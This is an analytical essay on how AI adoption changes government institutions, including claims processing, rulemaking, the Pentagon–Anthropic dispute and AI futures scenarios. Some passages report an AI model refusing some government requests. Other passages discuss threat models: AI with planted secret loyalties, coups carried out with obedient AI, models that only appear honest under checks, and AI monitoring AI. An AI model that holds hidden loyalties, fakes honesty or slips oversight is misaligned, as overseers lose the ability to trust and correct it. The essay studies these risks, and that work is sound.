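Faster decisions are also less useful if they are wrong. The department says it decides 94% of individual medical issues correctly, but only 83% of whole claims. These figures are compatible because a claim with three issues, each 94% likely to be right, has an 83% chance (0.94³) of being right on all three. The department's target for individual issues is 98%. Accuracy was closer to 97% in early 2022, though the drop since then may have more to do with inexperienced new staff than with AI.

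Faster decisions may move some of the backlog to the appeals board. The Department of Veterans Affairs says the share of decisions that veterans appeal has stayed at about 11%, so more decisions mean more appeals. The department's watchdog also reviewed fully automated decisions on survivors' benefits and found legal or procedural problems in almost all the decisions and letters, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office.

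The Social Security Administration says it has cut its backlog of initial disability claims from nearly 1.3 million in 2024 to 853,000 (GovCIO Media, *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization*). The agency credits modernisation in general, so it is unclear how much AI contributed.

Both agencies decide huge numbers of fairly similar cases, and one trained employee can usually settle a case without a vote or a public consultation. Faster work helps a planning department less. Britain's Extract tool digitises an old planning record in about three minutes instead of one to two hours, according to the Guildford Society, a local civic group. But digitising records is a small part of the department's work, and a disputed housing scheme still has to wait for the committee.

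### Are governments making rules faster?

If AI had already sped up American rulemaking, agencies might be finishing more rules. Leahey gives these figures for two months of 2026, with the same months of earlier years:

| Month | Final rules | Proposed rules | Rules marked significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 239 | 127 | 34 |
| September 2026 | 216 | 142 | 21 |
| October 2024 | 275 | 126 | 41 |
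| October 2026 | 234 | 139 | 22 |

October 2025 would be a misleading baseline because the government had shut down and agencies published only 99 final rules that month. Compared with that figure, output would appear to have more than doubled.

In both pairs of months, agencies proposed slightly more rules than before and finished fewer. Faster drafting would produce that pattern if the later steps took as long as before, but so would many other things. Two months are a small sample, and some rules proposed in 2026 won't become final until 2027 or later. The counts also don't show how long any rule took. An agency that wanted fewer rules could finish each one in half the time and still publish fewer than before.

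The Trump administration wants fewer rules. In January 2025 the president told agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for every new one. In April he told them to repeal rules they considered unlawful, without public comment where the law's good-cause exception allowed it. Skipping comment could save more time on a repeal than any drafting tool, and it doesn't require AI.

Political will can speed up decisions without AI. In March 2020, a $2.2 trillion US relief package became law 16 days after the World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic. To separate AI's effect from that of politics, researchers would have to compare how long similar rules took under the same administration at agencies that drafted them with AI and agencies that didn't. The dates are public, but agencies don't disclose which rules they used AI on.

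### The pressure to cut review

In the invented example, AI cuts drafting from a quarter of the regulation's 24 months to about 3% of a new total of 18.6 months. A minister who wants to go faster will therefore try to save time in the other 97%, which includes all the checking. Reviewers now look like the obstacle, even though they are no slower than before. A similar pressure may have affected the software company where AI took over much of the code review from people.

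Agencies have a good case for cutting some review time. Delay is expensive and sometimes leads to deaths, as when patients wait for a drug that turns out to be safe. Much of what agencies call review time is waiting. If a draft sits in an inbox for 80 days and somebody reads it for two, the agency could cut most of that time without losing any scrutiny. It could also let lawyers and economists read a draft at the same time. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation gives the familiar argument that automating tedious steps leaves officials more time for the substance of a rule, but warns that automating the steps the law requires may defeat their purpose.

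The first argument against is that faster drafting gives reviewers more mistakes to catch, even if AI is no more careless than people. Suppose an agency drafts ten rules a year, two of them have a serious flaw, and reviewers catch three quarters of such flaws. One flawed rule then gets through every two years. If AI triples the number of drafts and the same share are flawed, six have a serious flaw. If the same reviewers, with a third of the time for each draft, now catch only a third of the flaws, four flawed rules get through every year, eight times as many as before.

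An agency could count how often each review step changes a draft, and drop the steps that almost never do. The count would miss some of the benefit of review, because people tend to write more carefully when they know a sceptical lawyer will read the draft. But with the count, the agency can at least keep the reviews that find most of the mistakes.

Floods of submissions add to the pressure, since an office that can't read everything has to limit what it receives or reads. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded with AI tools, mostly for a single step such as sorting comments. In 14, they made it harder to apply or comment. Australia, for example, has considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese officials blocked some consultation submissions based on the sender's internet address. Such measures work quickly, but a fee that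 a campaign group can easily afford may stop a poor applicant with a good case. Authorities in Germany and Japan that dismissed consultation responses in batches may also have thrown out useful ones.

Institutions can ration attention in fairer ways. The British Academy, which funds research, sets a minimum score for grant applications and chooses partly at random among those above it, according to mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026). Reviewers then don't have to agonise over tiny differences. The same article suggests publishing answers to requests so that other people don't need to ask for the same information. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give every agency a year to set a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.

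Faster work can also reduce the share of decisions that get reviewed, even if no one decides to cut review. At the VA, a specialist checks three to five randomly chosen claims from each claims rater every month. If AI lets a rater decide 80 claims a month instead of 40 and the specialist still checks four, the share checked falls from 10% to 5%.

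## Who gains power when some institutions adopt AI faster than others?

Suppose a regulator goes from being able to inspect two AI systems a year to four, while the companies it oversees go from releasing two a year to ten. The regulator can inspect more systems than before, but it used to inspect every one and now misses six. The adoption gap is the difference in AI use between one institution, such as this regulator, and those it must oversee or compete with.

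### Why governments fall behind

Lizka Vaintrob argued in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that the US federal government was falling behind companies in adopting AI and would probably fall further. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. She attributed the gap to a shortage of technical staff, old computer systems, poorly organised data, slow purchasing and burdensome legal requirements. Officials also have little reason to take risks, because whoever chooses a new tool is blamed if it fails and gains little if it works. Companies, by contrast, may go bankrupt if they refuse to change, and AI companies can use their best models before anyone else can buy them.

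Vaintrob expects organisations that use AI well to gain money and experience that help them use it better. She also points out that if AI improves at an accelerating rate, an agency that stays a fixed time behind will face a growing gap in ability. Suppose the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months and an agency's tools are always a year old. When companies have systems that can do eight-hour tasks, the agency has systems that can do one-hour tasks. A year later, the companies' systems can do 64-hour tasks and the agency's can do eight-hour tasks. The difference has grown from seven hours to 56, although the ratio is still eight to one. How much this matters depends on the job. An inspector who has to repeat a 64-hour safety test can't do it with an eight-hour tool, but one who only checks parts of the test may manage.

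A government that falls far enough behind may be unable to understand new dangers in time or verify what companies tell it about their models, so the companies would in effect regulate themselves. Vaintrob also worries that democratic oversight could weaken, because groups that profit from AI can spend the money on influence and suppliers can use their position to avoid scrutiny. An agency that puts off adopting AI may also have to do it in a rush after a crisis, with less time for testing and perhaps fewer suppliers to choose from.

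She prefers measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff. She warns against agencies adopting everything as fast as possible, because AI in government could help somebody subvert the government, fail in dangerous ways or encourage a race with other countries.

One reader objected that governments have the competence to regulate AI but lack the will, and that officials who depend on AI tools will be even less willing to restrict the companies that make them. Vaintrob replied that regulation needs both will and competence, and that a government with no expertise of its own would be even easier to influence. Depending on AI tools could also make officials easier to mislead, for example if they used a company's model to judge that company's safety report.

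This objection applies most strongly to an agency that buys AI tools without hiring anyone who can test them. Such an agency would look more advanced in a survey of AI use, but it might regulate less well than an agency with fewer tools and ten good engineers.

### The gap since 2025

The federal government has almost certainly fallen further behind AI developers in adopting AI, and these are the companies that matter most for Vaintrob's argument. OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of agents far faster than federal agencies have added to their lists of AI uses. But the government may not be behind the typical American firm, since fewer than a quarter of firms in the Census Bureau's survey were using AI.

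Some offices can catch up quickly. In December 2026, Anthropic made a cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, available to approved US public-sector teams through a government cloud service, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). In an earlier pilot, some participants reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. The contractor Booz Allen said one analyst had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. These figures come from the participants themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. Anthropic expects checking the flaws to become the bottleneck, so an agency with the model but too few engineers may end up with a long list of known flaws it hasn't fixed.

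Gaps are also opening between countries. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) compares AI to the Black Death, which made labour scarce across Europe. The same shock strengthened serfdom in the east, where lords used their power to hold wages down, and weakened it in the west, where they did not. The United States and China have over 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people are offline. Nagar and Eaves expect institutions to diverge most if AI improves quickly and stays concentrated in a few countries. If it improves slowly and spreads widely, governments will have time to copy what works elsewhere.

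### Overseers inside the state

Parts of the same government also adopt AI at different speeds. When Vaintrob wrote, the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, although it had historically accounted for less than half of federal spending on information technology. She thinks the balance between branches could shift without anyone planning it, because a body that can handle more work tends to get more of it. A legislature might start relying on the defence ministry's analysis because its own would take a month longer.

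Congress has been slower to adopt AI. In March 2024 the House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft Copilot because it feared the assistant would leak data to cloud services the House hadn't approved. By the end of that year, 20,000 British civil servants had tried Copilot. House leaders didn't announce until September 2025 that they would begin giving it to staff. Congress also has fewer experts to advise it on what to ask an agency about AI, because it abolished its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

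Courts can have the opposite problem when staff adopt AI before the court changes how it checks their work. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity in the other. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

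The Government Accountability Office, the main auditor of federal spending, almost lost much of its capacity for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting its budget by nearly half, though Congress eventually kept the budget roughly level.

An auditor doesn't always need to match the speed of the agency it audits. Suppose an agency goes from 1,000 decisions a day to 100,000. A random sample of 400 will still give the overall error rate to within about five percentage points, as long as the auditor can see the records and tell which decisions are wrong. But a sample that small will probably miss rare mistakes. If one decision in 10,000 wrongly cuts off somebody's income, that happens ten times a day at the new speed, and a sample of 400 has only a 4% chance of including a case. To find such cases, the auditor would need complaints from the public or software that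 searches every record.

An overseer may also get its AI tools from the institution it oversees. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the executive agency that buys for much of the federal government, announced an agreement with Anthropic to offer its model Claude to all three branches. Six months later the president told agencies to stop using Claude, and the GSA immediately suspended it from its AI platform. A legislature that buys AI through the executive could lose access because of a dispute between the executive and the supplier.

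### The Pentagon and Anthropic

That quarrel began over two limits in a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets on its own. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these bans and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

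In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats implied conflicting views of Anthropic, as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

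Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and others began to stop using Claude, and the health department asked staff to work out what depended on it and what could replace it. The Pentagon then formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

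Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also said that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

Pentagon officials thought a private company should have no veto over lawful operations, and said they couldn't be sure that Anthropic's model, Claude, would work when a commander needed it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepts that described violence. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call the company in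 real time if it needed an exception to one of Anthropic's limits on Claude. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks a supplier creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product the military can't do without.

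Courts have treated the two labels differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court struck down the first. The law behind it concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she found no good evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a chance to respond first.

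On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second label by two votes to one. The law in that case covers anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate a system. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

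The courts' views of the technology are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Lin found that Anthropic can't change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has it. But Anthropic trains each new version, so before delivery it can still influence how Claude will behave. The Pentagon tests every version before using it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why these tests were insufficient. One possible reason is that no test can cover every order a commander might give.

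On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. His evidence is limited to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

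In this dispute, the government used its power as a customer to punish a supplier, whereas Vaintrob feared that suppliers would gain power over the government. The government could do this partly because it had alternatives. By September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If only one company could have done the work, Hegseth might have had to accept its terms.

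The alternatives didn't free the Pentagon from suppliers' limits, though. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts ban mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is disputed how much such limits restrain the military, and in a leaked memo Amodei had called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". The government also kept talking to Anthropic about its Mythos models while fighting it in court. Even a customer that can replace a company's current model fairly easily may still want its next one.

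### Staff who can refuse an order

Neither side in the dispute explained what should happen if someone gives an AI system an unlawful order. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the ability of human staff to refuse such orders is an important check on power. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out decisions and workers who will keep the economy going, and his orders fail if enough of them refuse. A leader who can replace these people with AI systems that obey only him no longer needs their cooperation.

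Soldiers and police can limit a leader's power by carrying out orders reluctantly, as many did in South Korea in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but crowds obstructed the soldiers and police, and enough lawmakers reached the chamber to vote against martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court later gave some of the credit to the forces' passivity. Machines that obeyed every order might have sealed the building before the vote.

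Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe two other dangers. A developer or an intruder could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which they would keep through later training and act on after the government had installed them widely. A few people could also get exclusive access to the best systems and use them to plan a seizure of power that nobody else could match.

The argument that AI could let a leader seize power with few human supporters assumes that AI will be able to do most of the work a government or an army depends on. Current systems can't replace a battalion, so a military coup that needs few people is still some way off. The argument also assumes that the systems will reliably obey whoever controls them. If they don't, the leader may be in as much danger as everyone else. Finally, it assumes that other people, such as judges, engineers and rival politicians, can't stop the leader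 in time.

Human refusal is also an unreliable protection. Soldiers have carried out many massacres, and officials sometimes obstruct lawful policies because they dislike them. An AI system trained to refuse unlawful orders might do so more consistently than a frightened conscript. Davidson and his colleagues want developers and governments to build in rules against obeying unlawful orders, test for secret loyalties and share access to powerful systems among several parties. But somebody has to decide what the system will treat as unlawful. The appeals court's reasoning suggests that a supplier which decides this alone could be dropped by the Pentagon, and a rule that the president alone defines won't restrain the president. The legislature and the courts could decide instead, but they have been slower to develop expertise in AI.

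Staff can also check a government in less dramatic ways, such as talking to a reporter, as Transportation Department employees did about the department's plan to write rules with Gemini. A smaller agency has fewer employees who might do this.

### Skills that staff may lose

An official can refuse a bad order or correct a bad draft only if they can tell that it is bad. Some evidence, nearly all of it from outside government, suggests that people who rely on AI become worse at doing the work themselves.

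Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. They were all experienced, so the drop wasn't due to beginners failing to learn. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the drop.

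Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment for Anthropic on learning a new skill. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a test without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the test, compared with 67% for the others. They finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who just had it write the code. The test came straight after the tasks, so the experiment didn't measure the effects after months at work.

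Older research on pilots suggests that thinking skills may fade before manual ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they were worse at keeping track of their position without a moving map, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same is true in government, a lawyer who has supervised AI drafts for five years may still write a good paragraph but no longer notice when an argument is missing a step.

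Skill loss isn't inevitable. In a study of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some an ordinary chatbot for maths practice and others a version that offered hints designed by teachers. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without one. The version with hints largely removed this effect.

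Some skills stop being worth keeping. Few offices, for example, need anyone who can do long division quickly. Agencies should worry more about skills they would need if the AI were wrong, unavailable or under somebody else's control. An agency that suddenly had to give up Claude in February 2026 could switch to another model. It would have had a harder time if a court had banned it from using any AI for the task and none of its staff remembered how to do it.

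### Cutting government in expectation of AI

Institutions may also lose skilled people before AI can do their work. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that bold claims about AGI were plausibly among the justifications for DOGE's cost-cutting. Before DOGE started, he told somebody close to it that removing the government's ability to make decisions would make it harder for America to act in the world. In his paraphrase, the person replied that this didn't matter, because AGI would arrive by late 2026.

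Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (2026), a later post by Farrell, blames a mistaken picture of bureaucracy as centralised coordination. A cleverer machine could replace an agency that only passed instructions down and information up, but much of an agency's work consists of people with different interests and partial knowledge adjusting to one another. A benefits office, for example, may work because one clerk knows which hospital always fills in the form wrongly. If the office cuts her job to save her salary, it may discover only later that nobody had written this down.

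One conversation with someone who had no formal position in DOGE is weak evidence of why the cuts happened, and many supporters wanted a smaller government for reasons unrelated to AI. Farrell's practical point holds even if he is wrong about the motives. Cuts take effect immediately, while an agency needs time to buy AI, test it and reorganise around it. Even if the forecast about AGI were correct, the agency would go through a period with neither the staff nor a working replacement. It would also lack people who could choose a supplier or notice that a system was failing.

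Farrell's criticism is compatible with Vaintrob's case for adoption, because Vaintrob wants the government to hire and keep technical staff. But the criticism is a reason not to measure adoption by how many jobs an agency has removed.

### When institutions need people less

If AI eventually replaces most staff, the effects may reach well beyond the agencies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without a coup or a rebellious AI. States, companies and culture serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Governments need workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and citizens to keep order, and companies need employees and customers. If AI can supply the labour, the revenue and the decisions, institutions will have less reason to do what people want.

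More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, most of them on wages. A government that let its people become too poor or ill to work would soon have trouble paying its bills. If most revenue instead came from companies run by AI, the government could neglect schools and hospitals without losing much money. Some states with large oil revenues have neglected their citizens in this way.

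Kulveit and his colleagues think pressures in one part of society would spread to others. AI-run companies would have more money to lobby the state, the state could use AI to shape public opinion, and people with little economic power would find it harder to resist either. Each step could look sensible at the time. For example, a ministry would save money by automating an office and fall behind if it refused.

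The argument holds only if AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly all important roles, competition is too strong for governments and companies to agree to hold back, and formal powers such as voting are too weak without economic power behind them. All three conditions are uncertain. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it has used the oil money to fund generous public services. Pensioners in many democracies get a large share of public spending because they vote, although most no longer work.

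Critics also ask why people would let this happen if they had trustworthy AI advisers, like those Carl Shulman describes, to warn them. But people can't always solve a problem they've been warned about, especially when any country that slows down alone expects to lose out to its rivals. The outcome may depend on whether voters still have enough power to act on the advice when they get it.

Current evidence can't settle this, because governments still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The process Kulveit and his colleagues describe would mostly happen after AI had become far more capable, and perhaps after the decisive period. An earlier, partial version is easier to imagine. A government that uses AI to answer letters, process claims and draft rules will depend less on its junior officials, who are often the ones who know how its policies affect the public.

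## Where does a plan go wrong if it holds institutions fixed?

Planners differ in which institutions they allow to change. Karnofsky's 2022 nearcast holds nearly everything outside the AI company fixed. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that changes much faster than the government around it as it works toward superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and better known as Plan A, governments change too. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

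In Plan A, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to regulate AI jointly. Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains how this works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI together, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would have arrived without the deal, to 2040.

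The planners don't expect this to happen. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual planners give it a 3–15% chance. They also estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement, if made, would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years.

### Understanding and believing a warning

In setting out the Magma scenario, Karnofsky doesn't say when a government learns that transformative AI is close, or how long its officials take to understand what that means. His later pieces introduce IAIA, a hypothetical agency that also has to decide what to do with safe AI systems. No such agency exists, so even a nearcast can add an institution to today's world.

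In *AI 2027*, outsiders fall further behind as research speeds up. OpenBrain treats the danger of its internal models as a reason not to tell people about them, which leaves the public with "an increasingly delayed understanding of the frontier of AI capabilities". The AI Futures Project runs a role-playing exercise based on the scenario, and says in its description that major government intervention is unlikely before somebody builds an automated research engineer.

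That seems right about dangers that officials need technical knowledge to see. But governments can act quickly in a dispute they understand, as the Pentagon did when it gave Anthropic three days to change its contract terms. Officials may need much longer to understand a warning about AI than to act on it.

In Plan A, a series of alarming events convinces Washington that it is losing control. Astral Codex Ten calls these events "Mythos moments", after Anthropic's model. According to Zvi's summary in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the winner adopts a bold policy in 2029. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this relied on a large unstated assumption, that politicians would see AI the way AI safety researchers do, as a race to superintelligence that is inseparable from the rivalry with China. A president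 who thought of AI mainly as a threat to jobs could be just as alarmed and see no reason to talk to Beijing.

Zvi replies that political proposals often look naive until events make them compelling, and that the government's actual response to Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. This is a fair reason not to call Plan A impossible, but it doesn't make Plan A's particular response more likely than, for example, a government takeover of the AI companies, which the same reader thought the planners had neglected.

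Leaders may also understand a warning but not believe it. This hardly comes up in the nearcast, because Magma's own leaders make the main decisions. In an early chapter of *AI 2027*, "OpenBrain reassures the government that the model has been 'aligned'" and will refuse malicious requests. The company's alignment team wonders whether the training has made the model honest or only taught it to look honest when somebody can check, but the government apparently doesn't hear about this doubt.

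Later in the scenario, an insider leaks the doubts about a more advanced model, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings. Given the same evidence, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would switch the ending.

Plan A relies on AI to make evidence more convincing. Its planners hope that today's forecasting tools will grow into trusted advisers for voters, politicians and the media, much like those Carl Shulman describes. According to Astral Codex Ten, these advisers create the political will for many of the plan's later reforms. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, agrees that AI will make political decisions more thoughtful on roughly the plan's timetable, but notes that in the plan this will "just barely happen in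 time". In the plan, reliable lie detection, which would help each country trust the other, doesn't arrive until 2037, years after the deal has to begin.

People might also reject the advisers. *What's important in AI for epistemics* suggests that people may oppose a new AI method if the first thing they learn about it is that it will contradict their beliefs. If a president's first AI forecast is that his China policy will fail, he may stop asking for forecasts. Better inspections wouldn't solve this either. As a commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* put it, evidence can appear and "the people in charge can still explain it away".

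### Technical ability inside the state

A government that can test a model itself doesn't have to trust anyone else's results. In the nearcast, Magma works to make its own systems safe, and in the early chapters of *AI 2027* the government relies on OpenBrain's account. In Plan A, outside evaluators do much of the analysis and have access to the companies' research.

Friedman thinks outside evaluators solve only part of the problem. An agency that relies on them needs fewer experts of its own, but it still needs legal authority, people who can buy the right equipment, and a way to enforce its decisions. He argues that state capacity is specific to particular tasks, and that a government can't gain the capacities it lacks just by becoming frightened. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure, but less suited to independent audits and honest disclosure. The United States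 has stronger legal institutions and more private expertise, but finds it harder to direct companies quickly. In his view, Plan A in effect assumes that each country also has the other's strengths.

In a scene quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Xi Jinping agrees to ban a risky kind of AI training if the United States does the same, and the two countries' regulators are left to settle the details. The scene doesn't show them doing this, but it is some of the hardest technical work, and the details would probably decide whether the ban worked. For example, a regulator would have to define the banned training closely enough to recognise it in a company's code, and then notice when the company had found a slightly different method with the same effect.

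The American government has less experience leading AI projects than other large projects. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* looks at 35 past American innovations and finds that the government led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the AI developments. The groups are small, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but they are consistent with a government that mostly buys its AI from companies.

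Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Plan A, says in Zvi's collection of reactions that the plan is reasonably robust to governments implementing it partially or poorly, because verification and transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves. But the verification equipment isn't ready. Astral Codex Ten estimates that developing it would take one to two years, and Friedman reports that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

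### Keeping up inside the company

If Magma holds a system back, the delay is useful only if people learn something from it. Managers who can think carefully about a few large decisions may not cope with hundreds of small ones.

*AI 2027* departs furthest from today's institutions on this point. In early 2026, AI lets OpenBrain make algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. By the middle of 2027, the AIs make a week's worth of progress overnight while its researchers sleep. A forum summary of *AI 2027* describes the company as becoming a corporation of AIs, with a shrinking number of increasingly sidelined human managers. At that speed, if the managers took ten days to review an alarming result, the AIs would do at least ten weeks' worth of research in the meantime, some of which might build on the fault under review.

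Plan A slows the AI systems down and has AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. The monitoring systems pass anything suspicious to people, whose attention is limited. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a billion AI workers each do one suspicious thing a year. People would get about 2.7 million reports a day. If each person could check 50 a day, the job would take about 55,000 people. The monitoring systems could sort the reports first, but then people would depend on AI to identify which AI systems to worry about.

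### Response time and warning time

All four assumptions affect whether a government can respond in time. Suppose a government has six months between a warning and the arrival of a decisive system, after which any decision would come too late. It has to verify the warning and then decide what to do. The figures below are invented, in months:

| Situation | Warning | Verifying | Deciding | Total response | Outcome |
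|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government works as it does today | 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 months late |
| AI speeds up both steps | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 months to spare |
| Disputed AI-made evidence slows verification | 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 months late |
| AI speeds up both steps, but also AI research | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 months late |

In the third situation, the company, its rivals and a foreign government might each publish a long technical report, largely written by AI, and the reports might contradict one another. Officials would have to work out which test results were real before they could discuss how to respond.

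A planner who assumed that the government would keep working as it does today would not rely on it, and might advise Magma to act alone. That would be a mistake in the second situation, where the government could have stepped in with two months to spare. A planner who noticed only that officials were getting faster would rely on the government, and would be wrong in the fourth situation, where its response time has halved but the warning time has shrunk by two-thirds.

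So a planner has to compare response time with warning time, and allow for AI changing both. Knowing only that a government has become faster doesn't help much. Even the slow government in the first row would respond in time with nine months' warning.

Averages can be misleading too. If the warning is equally likely to come two months or ten months ahead, a government that takes four months to respond will be late half the time, even though the average warning is six months.

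The example is simpler than real life. Officials can draft an order while the tests are still running, so the two steps may overlap. Warnings are also rarely clear, dated events, so a ministry might spend two of its six months arguing about whether it has received one.

The same comparison raises a timing problem for Plan A. If a new president takes office in January 2029 and superintelligence would otherwise arrive in the middle of 2030, the country has about 17 months. Developing the verification equipment could take that long or longer, unless somebody starts before politicians are convinced. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how the planners fill the gap with a rushed, temporary deal.

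The warning could be even shorter. *AI 2027* predicted that three advances would arrive within months of one another: an AI that codes better than any human, an AI that can do AI research, and then superintelligence. A government that began its three months of verification when the first arrived might not finish until after the second. But if progress were slower, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, even the government that needs eight months would have plenty of time, and planners could worry more about whether it would decide well.

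### The case for holding institutions fixed

Karnofsky gave three reasons for imagining a world like today's: it gives planners a simple starting point, planning matters most if AI comes soon, and people can learn by repeating the exercise.

Reactions to Plan A show why simplicity is useful. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism, and Zvi says many others had the same trouble. When a planner changes the president, the Chinese leadership, the economy and the public's sources of information at once, it is hard to tell which changes the advice depends on. In a nearcast, a planner can change one thing and check whether the advice still holds.

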